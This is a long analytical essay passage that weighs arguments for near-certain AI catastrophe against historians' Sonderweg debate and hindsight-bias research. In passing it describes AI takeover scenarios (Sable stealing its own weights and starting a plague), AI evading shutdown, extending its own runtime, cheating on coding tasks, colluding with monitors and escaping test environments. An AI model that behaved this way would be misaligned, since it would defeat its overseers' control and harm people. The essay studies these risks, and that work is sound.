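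Superintelligence does not exist, so Barnett and colleagues ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about the AI systems that come before it. Every day millions of people use AI in situations that its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever it wants. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could say the same about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but it would be silly to think so without specific evidence.

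As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour, including a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" and chatbots that drove users into delusion. They say this is just what we should expect if AI has "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the list fits human drives better. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable ones friendly, and then said their theory had always been compatible with the new evidence.

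The reply about human drives is only partly convincing, because an AI with humanlike aims could still be dangerous. In a comment on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one reader points out that a superintelligent human might be disastrous too, because people are often selfish.

The accusation of explaining everything after the fact is harder to answer. The best answer starts with Soares's point that an AI with strange aims may also behave well in training. If so, friendly chatbots support neither theory, and anyone sure that a superintelligence will be safe is also relying on an untested claim. Another commenter argues that logic can fill some of the gap. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers that present models simply can't carry out yet, that is a reason to worry about future models that can.

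People at MIRI also predict what they will see first. Harms expects AI systems to gather power and avoid shutdown in small ways, and he predicts that their first thoughts of a takeover will sound kind, such as a wish to reach more people to help them. One early sign he mentions is an AI research program that altered its own environment to get more time to work. But Barak would expect that too, because the extra time helped with the task. A more revealing test is whether models seek power when it doesn't help with their task. If they do this more as they become more capable, that would be strong evidence against Barak's view. Harms should worry less if they still don't do it after becoming much more capable.

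Yudkowsky has made other predictions that people can check. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an online discussion of his record and Christiano's, one participant puts Christiano slightly ahead but recalls that Christiano lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. That bet was about how quickly AI would improve, so the result is little evidence of what a superintelligence would want.

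These arguments support the claim that AI is dangerous better than they support near-certainty about loss of control. If friendly chatbots don't make the theory less likely, they can't justify more confidence in it either. That confidence has to come from the reasoning and from the years of failed searches that Harms describes. Those failures are real evidence, but a small institute's failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that thousands of researchers, with far more money and with AI to help them, will fail too.

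### What the book leaves unsettled

In the Lawfare review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have not conclusively settled, and perhaps could not settle, three questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen beforehand.

On alignment, Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares answer analogies with more analogies. They argue, for example, that superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons, which cannot copy or improve themselves. He replies that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. His main reason for hope is that AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an AI clever enough to solve alignment alone would be too dangerous to trust, and that people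 cannot tell good proposals from bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is useful and still safe enough to work with.

In a passage Harms quotes, Yudkowsky argues that people would struggle to judge proposals from an AI that might be lying. For ten years they have been unable to agree whether he or Christiano is right about alignment, even though, he says, both are honest, and a possibly dishonest AI would be even harder to judge. This is a serious problem for any plan that researchers can judge only by argument. It matters less when they can test a method on a weaker model, though a superintelligence might still behave differently.

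Kraus also doubts that a misaligned AI would necessarily win, because intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, an AI called Sable thinks in a language its makers cannot read, steals a copy of itself and gets access to biological laboratories. Kraus thinks people could make each of these steps harder. By the time a superintelligence exists, there could also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agents might cooperate with one another and leave people out. Barak raises a similar question about monitors.

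Kraus thinks the book sometimes assumes that society will "sleepwalk" into superintelligence. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved when Kraus wrote. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI laws, and nobody suspects an AI when Sable starts a plague that lasts for years. Yudkowsky and Soares say the story is not a prediction, but they also say that humanity is not great at responding to shocks. Barak's examples suggest that responses vary a good deal. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 and slowly to climate change, and nobody knows which of these the response to AI will resemble.

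Yudkowsky told a journalist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus calls this claim premature, but he does not think the sceptics have won, and he thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### Which objections historians would recognise

The complaint that evidence was chosen to fit the ending is the one closest to the German debate. Historians treated both the liberals of 1848 and their defeat as steps towards Hitler. Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar mistake when they count a chatbot's bad behaviour as support for their theory and dismiss its good behaviour as a product of training. The resemblance is only partial, because Yudkowsky and Soares do not say that friendly chatbots confirm their theory, and because bad behaviour can be more informative than good behaviour if developers have trained hard against it.

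Kraus's complaint about analogies resembles the argument over which countries historians should compare with Germany, except that AI has no suitable comparison. The critics' analogies have the same problem. Barnett and colleagues point out that cars and planes became safer as engineers built them, watched them fail and improved them, but a car, unlike an AI, cannot hide its faults on purpose. They also mock Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of AI to dragons that grow up and roast their owners, because nobody has raised a dragon. But nobody has tried their own example either, which is genetically engineering cleverer humans over many generations.

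Nipperdey's objection that historians ignored the alternatives people had at the time also resembles some objections in the AI debate. Kraus says the book underrates public alarm. Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line between an AI too weak to resist correction and one that can defeat everyone. They place Microsoft somewhere in between, because nobody could easily switch it off, but it could not easily take over the world. AI may stay in that position long enough for people to correct its faults.

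Harms defends the book much as Grebing and von der Brelie-Lewien defended the Sonderweg historians. They argued that the historians had not flatly said Weimar was doomed, and he insists that MIRI predicts "conditional doom, but also conditional hope". Grebing and von der Brelie-Lewien conceded, however, that the Sonderweg thesis had discouraged other research, and the blogger similarly fears that readers will think everything except a ban is futile. Harms replies that he works on alignment at MIRI himself.

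People who assume that AI development will end in one particular way can also overlook other bad outcomes. Barak's best guess is that if AI turns out badly, the result will be a "hot mess" with no single cause. He compares it to the First World War, which grew into a long global conflict that nobody had intended. He worries that measures against one danger could worsen another. For example, a government that lets only a few trusted people use the best AI may prevent a terrorist attack but also give those people too much power.

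Other objections are purely technical and have no equivalent in the debate about Germany. Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution is a poor model for AI training because it can change only genes, which influence behaviour indirectly and contain nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, so they think it is more like learning in the brain. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too, and in that sense you do get what you train for. Harms answers that training rewards an AI for what it does, regardless of why it does it. He adds that even if the training worked perfectly, the AI would also learn its trainers' mistakes, so slaveholders who used RLHF would get an AI that argued for slavery.

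Researchers can test some of these technical questions, for instance by giving AI monitors a chance to collude with the models they watch. If the monitors regularly colluded, and did so more often as they became more capable, the case that loss of control is nearly certain would be much stronger, even if its defenders had chosen their earlier examples badly.

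## Whether imagining a catastrophe distorts judgement as knowing of one does

The charge that Yudkowsky and Soares fit the evidence to the ending they expect is partly a claim about psychology, like the charge against the Sonderweg historians. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run many experiments on people who know how a story ended, and fewer on people who have only imagined an ending.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely or foreseeable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He called it "creeping determinism" because people come to feel that an event was more or less bound to happen and don't notice that learning of it has changed their judgement.

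### The British and the Gurkhas

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word passage about a war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and fought in mountains that suited them. The British commanders were used to war on the plains, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers learned caution only after some painful defeats. Fischhoff chose an unfamiliar war so that the students would not already know who had won.

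One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving the war's outcome, which was different for each group. The British really did win, so three of the four groups read something false. All the students then judged, in the light of the passage, how probable each of the four possible endings had been. These are the averages for the 100 students who did the experiment in English:

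| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told this ending | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 2.6 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 2.3 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 2.6 |

The probability students gave to a British victory rose from about 33% to about 57%. The false endings had much the same effect as the true one, so the students were not just recognising the true ending.

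Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using the Gurkha war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients. They gave him 24 comparisons between people who had been told an ending and people who had not. In all 24, people who had been told the ending gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and the odds roughly doubled. The largest rise was 23.4 points, for the British victory, so quoting that result alone makes the effect look about twice as big as it usually was.

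Fischhoff also asked students how much each fact in the passage had mattered to the result, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who thought the British had won rated the officers' hard lessons 5.8 on average, compared with 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 among those told nothing. To someone who knows the British won, the defeats look like the moment when they learned how to win, rather than just defeats. Namier's treatment of the liberals of 1848 as forerunners of Hitler may partly reflect the same habit, though he had other reasons for disliking them.

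In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They mostly failed. Knowing the ending still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points on average, and by 8.7 points when other students guessed what people who had never heard it would say. A historian who tries to see 1848 as the Frankfurt liberals saw it may therefore sincerely believe she has set 1933 aside when she hasn't.

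### How far this is from inevitability

Only 2.1 percent of the students who were told an ending called it certain. The rest thought the war, riot or therapy could have gone differently, even though they believed they knew how it had gone.

In the invented figures used earlier for the moderate Sonderweg thesis, Germany's peculiarities gave its democracy a 40 percent chance of collapse. If hindsight doubled the odds, a historian would put the chance at 57 percent. She would make the serious mistake of thinking that the republic had been more likely to fall than to survive, but her estimate would still be far below what the strong thesis claims. If she said that collapse had been 95 percent likely, a hindsight bias of this size could not be the main reason.

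Hindsight may bias historians more than it biased Fischhoff's students, who spent less than half an hour on a war they had no stake in. Wehler spent his career on a catastrophe he had lived through. The dissertation *I knew it all along* also found that a text distorted by hindsight can increase its readers' bias, so a small bias might grow as one generation of historians teaches the next, though nobody has measured by how much.

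Some of the rise may also be reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars exactly like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the judge hears that they won the fifth war, he should raise his estimate for the next. Similarly, the fall of the Weimar Republic is some evidence of how weak it was. Fischhoff suspected that most of the change in his students' estimates was not learning of this kind, but he admitted that nobody can say what the correct probability of a unique event was. His second experiment is better evidence of a real error, because those students tried to ignore the ending and could not.

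Hindsight can also affect two different beliefs, that an event was inevitable and that people could have foreseen it. *Hindsight Bias*, an overview of the research by Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), mentions a study of Leipzig's failed bid for the Olympics, which people saw in hindsight as both inevitable and unforeseeable. Those two judgements are consistent, so a critic who shows that nobody in 1871 foresaw Hitler has not yet answered a historian who says that Hitler was inevitable. The critic has, however, answered a historian who blames the voters of 1871 for not seeing what was coming.

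### Two replications that disagree

Surprisingly few people have repeated the famous Gurkha experiment. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures.

The successful replication was *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), which repeated Fischhoff's second experiment very closely with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. At that size, about two times in three, a person who had heard the ending would give it a higher probability than a person who hadn't.

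Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, registered their plan in advance and repeated the experiment with 431 Brazilians. They found no significant difference between people who knew an ending and people who didn't. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, a fifth of what Chen and colleagues found. The other failed replication in the atlas is by Pinto in 2024. Its result is worded almost exactly like Seda's, so it may be the same study counted twice.

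The smaller sample does not explain the disagreement. If Seda and colleagues divided their 431 people into five groups, as Fischhoff's design requires, each group had about 86, and comparing two of them would have revealed an effect of 0.60 more than nine times in ten. In Fischhoff's second experiment, the effect was strong for the riot and the two patients but almost absent for the Gurkha war. Students told to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8 percent, and students who had never heard of it gave it 29.4. Fischhoff attributed this to chance, but the effect may instead depend a good deal on the story and on who reads it, which could help explain the disagreement.

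Neither replication directly tests his first experiment, the one with 24 rises out of 24, because people in the second one were trying to ignore the ending. But the evidence for hindsight bias goes beyond the Gurkha experiments. By 2007, according to Blank and colleagues, researchers had published more than 150 articles and chapters on it, covering medicine, law, politics and finance. In 1972, for example, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the things they thought had happened. The existence of hindsight bias is well supported, but the doubling of the odds is a rough figure from one set of experiments.

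### When nobody knows the ending

None of this applies directly to Yudkowsky and Soares, because the outcome of AI development is not yet known. It would apply indirectly if thinking hard about one outcome, or imagining that it had already happened, were enough to cause the bias.

Imagining a catastrophe as history seems to make little difference to how likely people think it is. In a footnote, Fischhoff reports five further experiments in which he set events either in the past or in the future without revealing how they turned out. People gave the possible outcomes the same likelihoods in both settings.

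Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington reached a similar conclusion about explanations in *Back to the Future* (1989). They asked people to explain events set in the past or the future, and told them the event was either certain or only possible. People who were told it was certain gave more reasons for it, and more of their reasons were concrete incidents, such as a quarrel or an accident. Whether the event was set in the past or the future mattered little in itself.

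Planners use this deliberately in a "premortem", an exercise popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. Barak's essay on AI takes the same approach, looking back from 2030, and he remains fairly hopeful. So a writer can assume a catastrophe for the length of an essay without becoming convinced that it will happen. But the exercise produces reasons for only one outcome, and people can easily forget that an equally determined search would have found reasons for another.

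Several experiments suggest that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two of them. In the first, before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than did those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but it did not change their predictions of how many games the team would win. In both experiments some students also had to explain the imagined result, which made no further difference.

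The usual explanation is the *availability heuristic*, in which people judge an event's probability by how easily they can picture it. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) lists half a dozen studies that fit this explanation. In one, people who imagined being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In another, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

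If ease of imagining is what matters, trying and failing to imagine something should make it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues tested this in the 1980s with an invented disease. Some students imagined having easily pictured symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others tried to imagine vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who had only read about the disease, the first group thought they were more likely to catch it and the second group thought they were less likely to.

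This matters for AI because many people find it hard to imagine how a computer program could defeat an army. The blogger's argument about John von Neumann may be a good one, but it is probably persuasive partly because people find it hard to picture von Neumann taking over the world. That difficulty is weak evidence about a system that could copy itself thousands of times.

The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that people who temporarily assume something is true start to see the whole problem from that point of view. They interpret ambiguous evidence to fit the assumption, look for more evidence of the same kind and find it hard to switch to a different assumption afterwards. If he is right, an AI forecaster who imagines a catastrophe is misled less by its vividness than by how she interprets the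 news once she has assumed it. If a model found a way round a broken server during a test, she would see an early sign of scheming if she had assumed a takeover, but eagerness to help if she had assumed that AI would turn out to be helpful.

### Knowing compared with supposing

These experiments show that imagining an outcome shifts judgement in the same direction as knowing about it, but not that it shifts judgement as much. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff came closer to a direct comparison in 1977. They described scientific experiments to people, including one in which a virgin rat was injected with blood from a rat that had just given birth, to see whether she would behave like a mother. Some people were told the first result, while others were only asked to suppose that it had come out one way or the other. Those told the result were more confident that further trials would repeat it.

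Chen and colleagues repeated this experiment too, with 608 people, and again found the effect, at 0.40 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. So knowing an outcome seems to affect people's confidence more than supposing it, at least over a few minutes and for questions about rats.

Imagining a catastrophe may shift judgement less than knowing of one does, but nearly all of the shift is error. A historian who raises her estimate of Weimar's weakness because Weimar fell is responding to a fact, even if she responds too strongly. Someone who raises her estimate of the chance of an AI takeover because she spent an afternoon imagining one has learned nothing about AI, unless she thought of a danger she had overlooked.

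*Imagining the Future* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2024) examines how people judge unfamiliar dangers, using a survey of 4,525 Americans about COVID-19 in 2020, when hardly anyone had much experience of the disease. Respondents estimated how many of 1,000 infected people would die. Their average answer was equivalent to 8.6 percent and the median was 3.3 percent, while scientists put the figure at about 0.7 percent.

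Much of the disagreement had little to do with the virus. People who had recently been in hospital for some other reason gave an average estimate of 11.8 percent, against 7.9 percent for everyone else. People who greatly overestimated how many Americans have red hair were also more pessimistic about COVID. The young were more worried about dying than the old, although the old were in far more danger. Bordalo and colleagues think that people imagine a new risk by drawing on whatever memories seem similar to it, so a stay in hospital makes death from a new disease easier to picture, while having survived many unrelated troubles over a long life makes it harder.

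They then tested the idea in an experiment that asked people to estimate the risk of a severe cyberattack, after reminding some of them of particular experiences. A reminder raised the estimate more if the experience seemed similar to a cyberattack, and it could also make other memories less likely to come to mind.

If people judge AI in the same way, their estimates will depend heavily on what AI reminds them of. MIRI writes about horses that lost their jobs to cars, and Barnett and colleagues write about cars that became safer. Readers can partly judge which comparison is better on its merits, but whichever one came to mind first will also have influenced them. People in the COVID surveys made errors in both directions, so knowing that imagination affects a forecast does not tell us whether the forecast is too high or too low.

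### How experts treat alternative histories

One might expect experts, such as historians, to do better than students and survey respondents. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, studied professional observers of world politics. A covering law is a general rule meant to explain particular events. One example is the rule that countries with nuclear weapons do not fight one another.

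They asked experts about moments when history might have gone differently, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Experts who liked simple explanations and had firm theories tended to reject the idea that a small change could have led to a different result. Someone who believed in nuclear deterrence, for instance, tended to think the two sides would have avoided war anyway.

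Such an expert can accept that the small change could have happened and still argue that history would soon have returned to the same result. Tetlock calls this kind of claim a *second-order counterfactual*. For example, someone might say that if Prussia had lost at Königgrätz in 1866, it would have won the next war, or that if one company refuses to build a superintelligence, another will build it. Such claims are sometimes true, but they are hard to refute, and people with a favourite theory have an obvious reason to make them. Tetlock and Lebow's results suggest that this is a real risk for anyone who has defended a single account of the future for twenty years.

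They also found an error in the opposite direction. In some of their experiments, experts had to break a general alternative, such as "the crisis ends in war", into more specific ones and consider each, such as a war confined to Cuba, one that spread elsewhere, and one in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Thinking in this detail raised the probability they gave to war as a whole. Some gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent, which is wrong whatever one believes about the 1962 crisis. The experts most open to alternatives, and so least likely to make the first error, were the most prone to this one.

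So the familiar advice to imagine how things might have gone otherwise can mislead. A historian who too eagerly took up Nipperdey's call to look for alternatives could describe ten plausible ways the Weimar Republic might have survived, and end up thinking its fall was a freak accident.

Lists about AI can mislead in the same way. Suppose a forecaster has no strong views and tends to give modest-sounding numbers. Asked about five independent routes to loss of control, she gives each a 10 percent chance, which makes the total risk about 41 percent. Asked instead about five successive chances to avert it, she gives each a 40 percent chance of working, which makes the risk about 8 percent, though she has learned nothing new. Soares and the blogger argue more carefully than this, but the form of their lists probably helps explain why Soares, who listed hurdles, arrived at more than 90 percent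 and the blogger, who listed chances of rescue, arrived at 2.6 percent.

### Stories about AI

People who warn about AI often do so by telling a story. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an invented company called OpenBrain almost month by month as its AI systems take over its researchers' work. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and in 2030 its AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, though only a few of them have much say.

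Writing a story like this is useful because the writer has to say who does what and when, so readers can point to the step they don't believe. They can't do that with "AI may become uncontrollable". Kokotajlo and his co-authors also ran about 25 role-playing exercises before they finished, and these may have turned up moves that none of them would have thought of alone.

Adding detail to a story makes it less probable but more convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. They asked some of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion followed by a break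 in relations cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. The forecasters found the break easier to believe when the invasion gave them a cause for it.

Yudkowsky knows this research well. He described the Gurkha experiment in an early blog post, *Hindsight bias*, and he and Soares warn readers not to take the story of Sable in their book as a prediction. They are right that their argument does not depend on the story, since all four steps appear outside the second part of the book, where the story is told.

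Such a warning may not help much. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, and Fischhoff's students could not disregard an ending when he asked them to. Those results concern endings that people believed were real, so they may not apply to a story that everybody knows is invented. But a reader who finishes the chapter on Sable thinking "not like that, of course, but something of the kind" has discounted the details and kept the ending, as the experiments would lead us to expect.

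*AI 2027* has a better safeguard in its two endings, and its authors also offered prizes for rival scenarios. The safeguard is only partial because both endings share the same story up to late 2027, including AI that is far better at research than people are. A reader who compares them will think harder about whether OpenBrain should slow down than about whether its AI would have improved so fast.

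Hopeful stories should have the same effect. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a future in which AI helps to cure most diseases within a decade. People who work at AI companies decide what gets built, and they often imagine futures like that one. If imagining a takeover makes Yudkowsky too pessimistic, imagining the cures probably makes some of them too optimistic.

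If imagining a catastrophe doubled the odds people give it, as hearing a reported ending did for Fischhoff's students, a person who would otherwise put the risk of losing control of AI at 15 percent would put it at 26 percent. That assumption is generous, since the evidence suggests that imagining does less than knowing. Even the strongest effect in Fischhoff's experiments, which multiplied the odds by 3.5, would raise her estimate only to 38 percent, well short of near certainty. Correcting for a doubling would lower a forecast of 90 percent to 82 percent, and correcting for the strongest effect would lower it to 72 percent.

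So bias of this size could make a frightened person somewhat more frightened, but it could not produce near-certainty from a moderate starting point. The calculation has an obvious weakness, because no experiment has followed people who thought about one catastrophe for two decades, mostly in the company of others who expected it too. The bias might grow over that time, as people interpret each piece of news in light of the catastrophe they expect and then treat it as another reason to expect it. Or years of argument with critics might reduce it. Either way, anyone who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are badly wrong will need to find the fault in their reasoning about AI, because the psychology does not show that there is one.

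Forecasters can take steps to reduce the bias. Blank and colleagues report that asking people to reason through other possible outcomes has sometimes reduced hindsight bias when warning them about it did not, though this usually takes a lot of effort. Tetlock and Lebow's results suggest also requiring the probabilities to add up to 100 percent. A forecaster could write several full scenarios, including some in which people keep control, and give each a probability, reserving some for futures she has not thought of. To raise the probability of one scenario, she would then have to say which of the others had become less likely.

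### Disasters that did not happen

Hindsight also distorts how people judge catastrophes they escaped. When Fischhoff's students were told that one ending had occurred, they became more likely to rule out the others. They gave a probability of zero to 11.5 percent of the endings that had supposedly not happened, compared with 8 percent among students who were told no ending. A disaster that did not happen is an ending of this kind, so it may come to look impossible as the years pass.

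Fischhoff used the example of nuclear war. Nobody can disprove a claim that the chance of one in the 1960s was 7 percent, or 98.6 percent. The only estimate we know to be wrong is 100 percent. So Morgenthau's 1979 forecast of a nuclear world war was wrong if he meant "ineluctably" literally. But the peace since then is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If the chance of such a war had been 1 percent every year, the world would have had a 62 percent chance of getting from 1979 to 2026 without one. That risk would be alarming, yet most people who lived through it would come to think the alarm had been foolish.

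The record is even less informative about a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because people can look back only if it has not happened. They will find a long history of survival whether the danger was small or large.

Near misses are more useful, but people often draw the wrong lesson from them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including some at NASA, to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but participants rated him nearly as highly when the mission escaped disaster only by luck as when it went smoothly, and much more highly than when it failed. NASA had made the same mistake with its shuttles. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to see this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a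 piece of foam made a hole in the wing of *Columbia*, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry.

People could draw the same wrong lesson from the AI agents that escaped from their test environments in July 2026, and decide that such escapes are harmless because civilisation carried on as usual. What the escape shows about the risk depends on details that the outcome doesn't reveal, such as what the agents were trying to do and whether people stopped them by design or by luck.

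A warning is hardest to judge in hindsight when it led people to prevent the disaster. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years repairing computer systems that stored only the last two digits of the year. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that there had never been any real danger. Some of the spending probably was wasteful, since countries that had done much less also came through fairly well. If governments ban superintelligence everywhere and no catastrophe follows, historians will have no such countries to compare, and people in 2050 may find it very hard to tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong or governments listened to them in time.

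## When a trend or a shared end point justifies near-certainty

Knowing that imagination can raise or lower a forecast is not enough to judge whether the reasoning behind it is sound. People who feel nearly certain about the course of history mostly reason in one of three ways. They look back from an outcome to the conditions before it, extend a trend, or argue that many paths lead to the same end. Each can be sound, but each needs its own kind of evidence, and an event that happens only once provides little of it.

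### From an outcome back to its conditions

Imagine 100 countries between the world wars. Twenty have illiberal institutions, such as a parliament that cannot choose the government, and four of those turn fascist. Of the other 80, one does.

A historian who starts from the five fascist countries finds illiberal institutions in four of them, or 80 percent, and may conclude that such institutions lead to fascism. If she starts from the twenty countries with illiberal institutions, she finds that only four, or 20 percent, turned fascist. Both figures are correct, but only the second would have helped someone forecast whether a country with illiberal institutions would turn fascist.

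In this example, the institutions still raise the risk from 1.25 percent to 20 percent, so the moderate Sonderweg thesis would be true and the strong one badly wrong. Similarly, smoking causes most lung cancer, although most smokers never get the disease.

The historian could try to raise the 20 percent by adding conditions. Suppose five of the twenty countries had also lost a major war, including all four that turned fascist. The rate is now 80 percent. If she adds a powerful landed nobility and an unreformed bureaucracy, perhaps only one country still fits, and it turned fascist. The rate is then 100 percent, but it is based on a single case that she picked because of how it ended. Wehler's list of German conditions has this weakness. Only further cases could show whether such a list identifies a real danger or just describes Germany.

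Loss of control of AI has not happened, but people do look back at events that seem similar. MIRI's example of the horses that lost their work to cars is one of several familiar cases in which a more capable side replaced or destroyed a weaker one. Like the list of five fascist countries, these cases all have the same outcome. To learn how often the weaker side loses, we would also have to count the cases in which it did well. Rats, for example, have thrived alongside people, who are far cleverer and mostly want them dead. MIRI could answer that a superintelligence would be much better at getting rid of us than we are at getting rid of rats. That may be right, but it is an argument about how a superintelligence would behave, and the example of the horses adds little support for it.

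### Trends and laws

The best-known attack on forecasting history from trends is *The Poverty of Historicism*, which the philosopher Karl Popper published in 1944. He dedicated the 1957 book edition to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". By historicism he meant the view that laws make history's direction necessary, and that social scientists should discover those laws and predict where history is going.

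Popper accepted that history contains trends but, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, objected to treating them as laws. Unlike a law, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Marx, for example, expected factories and machines to go on accumulating. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, Popper replies that we should hardly expect this to continue in a country whose population was shrinking fast.

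Popper also described a case in which near-certainty is easy to justify. If every thread of a certain kind breaks when it carries more than one pound, and someone hangs two pounds on such a thread, we can be sure it will break. We have a law tested on many threads, and we know the facts about this one. But human history is a single process, so we have no other cases on which to test a law about its course. Popper compared the historicist to someone who watches one caterpillar very carefully and still cannot foresee the butterfly.

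The Nazi vote shows how badly a trend can mislead forecasters in either direction. It rose by 19 percentage points in the 22 months between September 1930 and July 1932. Anyone who extended that line would have expected the Nazis to have a majority by the autumn of 1933. Instead, their vote fell in November 1932, after the government had begun to ease austerity. A forecaster who then decided that the danger had passed would also have been wrong, because Hitler came to power through a private bargain that election results could not have shown.

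Popper had a second, more sweeping argument. What people know affects what they do, and nobody can predict future knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would mean making it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future of society. This goes too far, since we can be confident that physicists won't build a perpetual motion machine even though we can't say what they will discover. Still, the argument bears on one part of the case for near-certainty about AI, the expectation that researchers will not find a reliable way to control a superintelligence in time. That is a forecast about future knowledge, and unlike the forecast about perpetual motion, it isn't supported by any law of physics.

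People also change trends by noticing them. Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, gives the example of a yearly rise in share prices in January, which became less reliable once investors took it into account. Governments that read forecasts about AI might change the predicted trends in a similar way.

In *Historical Laws* (1959), the philosopher Herbert Marcuse complained that he often could not work out who had ever held the theory Popper was refuting. Yudkowsky and Soares could make the same complaint if someone used Popper against them. They predict what will happen if somebody builds a superintelligence with present methods, and Popper thought conditional predictions were the proper kind. But a conditional prediction still needs a law to support it, like the law about threads, and nobody has tested a law about superintelligence on even one case.

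### Many paths to one end

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they do not need to know the path, because all the likely paths lead to the same outcome. They compare this to predicting that an ice cube will melt without knowing where each molecule will go.

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, but a marble balanced on the ridge of a roof rolls down one side or the other, and a slight breeze can determine which. The marbles differ in how much a small change at the start affects where they end up. Neither is more random than the other, since both follow the same laws of physics.

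The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem uses this difference to define contingency in *Historical contingency* (1997). She proposes that the more sensitive an outcome is to initial conditions, the more contingent and the less necessary it is. On this definition, a historian can say that Germany had a tendency towards dictatorship without implying that German history had a purpose, and that Hindenburg's choice made a difference without first settling whether people have free will.

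On this definition, an event can be contingent even if earlier causes fully determined it. In *Nature and history*, Bouterse (2016) gives the example of the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in 1914. Even if earlier causes determined everything that happened that day, what historians know about the attempt on his life is consistent with both his survival and his death, and a world in which he survived might have grown more and more different from ours.

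Bouterse points out that such arguments depend on what counts as historically possible and what counts as a significantly different result. It is physically possible for Julius Caesar to wear a watch, but not historically possible given what we know about ancient Rome. Likewise, supposing that the liberals had machine guns cannot show that the revolution of 1848 might have succeeded. As for results, Ben-Menahem's later chapter *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009) connects an event's necessity with how we describe it, which fits the point that by January 1933 a dictatorship was harder to avoid than Hitler's appointment.

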